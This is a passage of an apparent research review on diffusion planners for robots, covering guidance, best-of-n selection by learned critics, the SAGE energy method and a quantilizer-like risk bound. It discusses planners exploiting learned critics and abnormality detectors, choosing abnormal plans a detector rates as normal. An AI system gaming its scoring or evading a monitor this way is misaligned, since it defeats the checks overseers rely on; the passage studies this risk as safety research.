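*Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) reports that using gradients to guide a diffusion planner towards a new intermediate goal often produces a poor or infeasible route. The generator is part of the problem because, as *DDAT* (2025) points out, Diffuser learns from data alone how states follow from actions, and no dynamics model enforces the connection.

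The planner can instead generate many plans without guidance and pick the one that a learned critic rates highest. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which this did better than guidance, possibly because guidance distorts the distribution that the model has learned. But picking the best of many plans brings back the optimiser's curse. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that increasing the number of samples can lead the planner to choose unfamiliar plans that the critic overrates. Its method trains the distribution of the starting noise to produce highly rated plans, with a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour.

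Lu and colleagues argue that one critic cannot do well at both recognising valuable plans, which may go beyond the recordings, and rejecting plans that the robot couldn't carry out. Their method, SAGE, uses a separate network for the second task, which predicts each next state from the current state and action. A plan's "energy" is the average error of these predictions over its first few steps. SAGE discards the plans with the highest energy, then picks from the rest by the critic's rating minus a multiple of the energy. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the actions in part of a recorded episode, the energy rose sharply in that part. SAGE also improved results on simulated walking, navigation and manipulation tasks.

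Like the round-trip check, the energy tests whether the actions fit the predicted changes, but it also adds another learned score to the objective. SAGE uses it only to choose among finished plans, so the planner has little chance to find its errors. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) instead follows the gradients of both a learned transition model and the reward at every denoising step. This makes plans more consistent if the transition model is right, but it also exposes that model to the kind of search that made Lee and colleagues' gap predictor less reliable.

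None of these studies guided the planner with an abnormality score, and most measured how well the planner did its task rather than how abnormal the outcome was. They support the claim that a guided planner can exploit a learned score, but they don't show how often it would choose an abnormal state that the detector scores as normal.

The case for diffusion planning is therefore strongest when it is used without guidance. If a planner picks one of n independent samples, the chance that it picks a harmful one is at most n times the chance that a single sample is harmful, whatever score it uses. With 50 samples, a risk of one in a million rises to at most one in 20,000. This bound is similar to the quantilizer's guarantee, and it also depends on how often the generator produces harmful plans.

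That rate could be higher than the recordings suggest, because Diffuser can join familiar pieces in new ways. Janner and colleagues trained it on straight paths and found it could combine them into V-shaped ones, which they count as a strength. In the kitchen recordings, people often carry dirty plates from the table and often put plates in the cupboard. A plan that joins the two and skips the washing looks ordinary at nearly every step.
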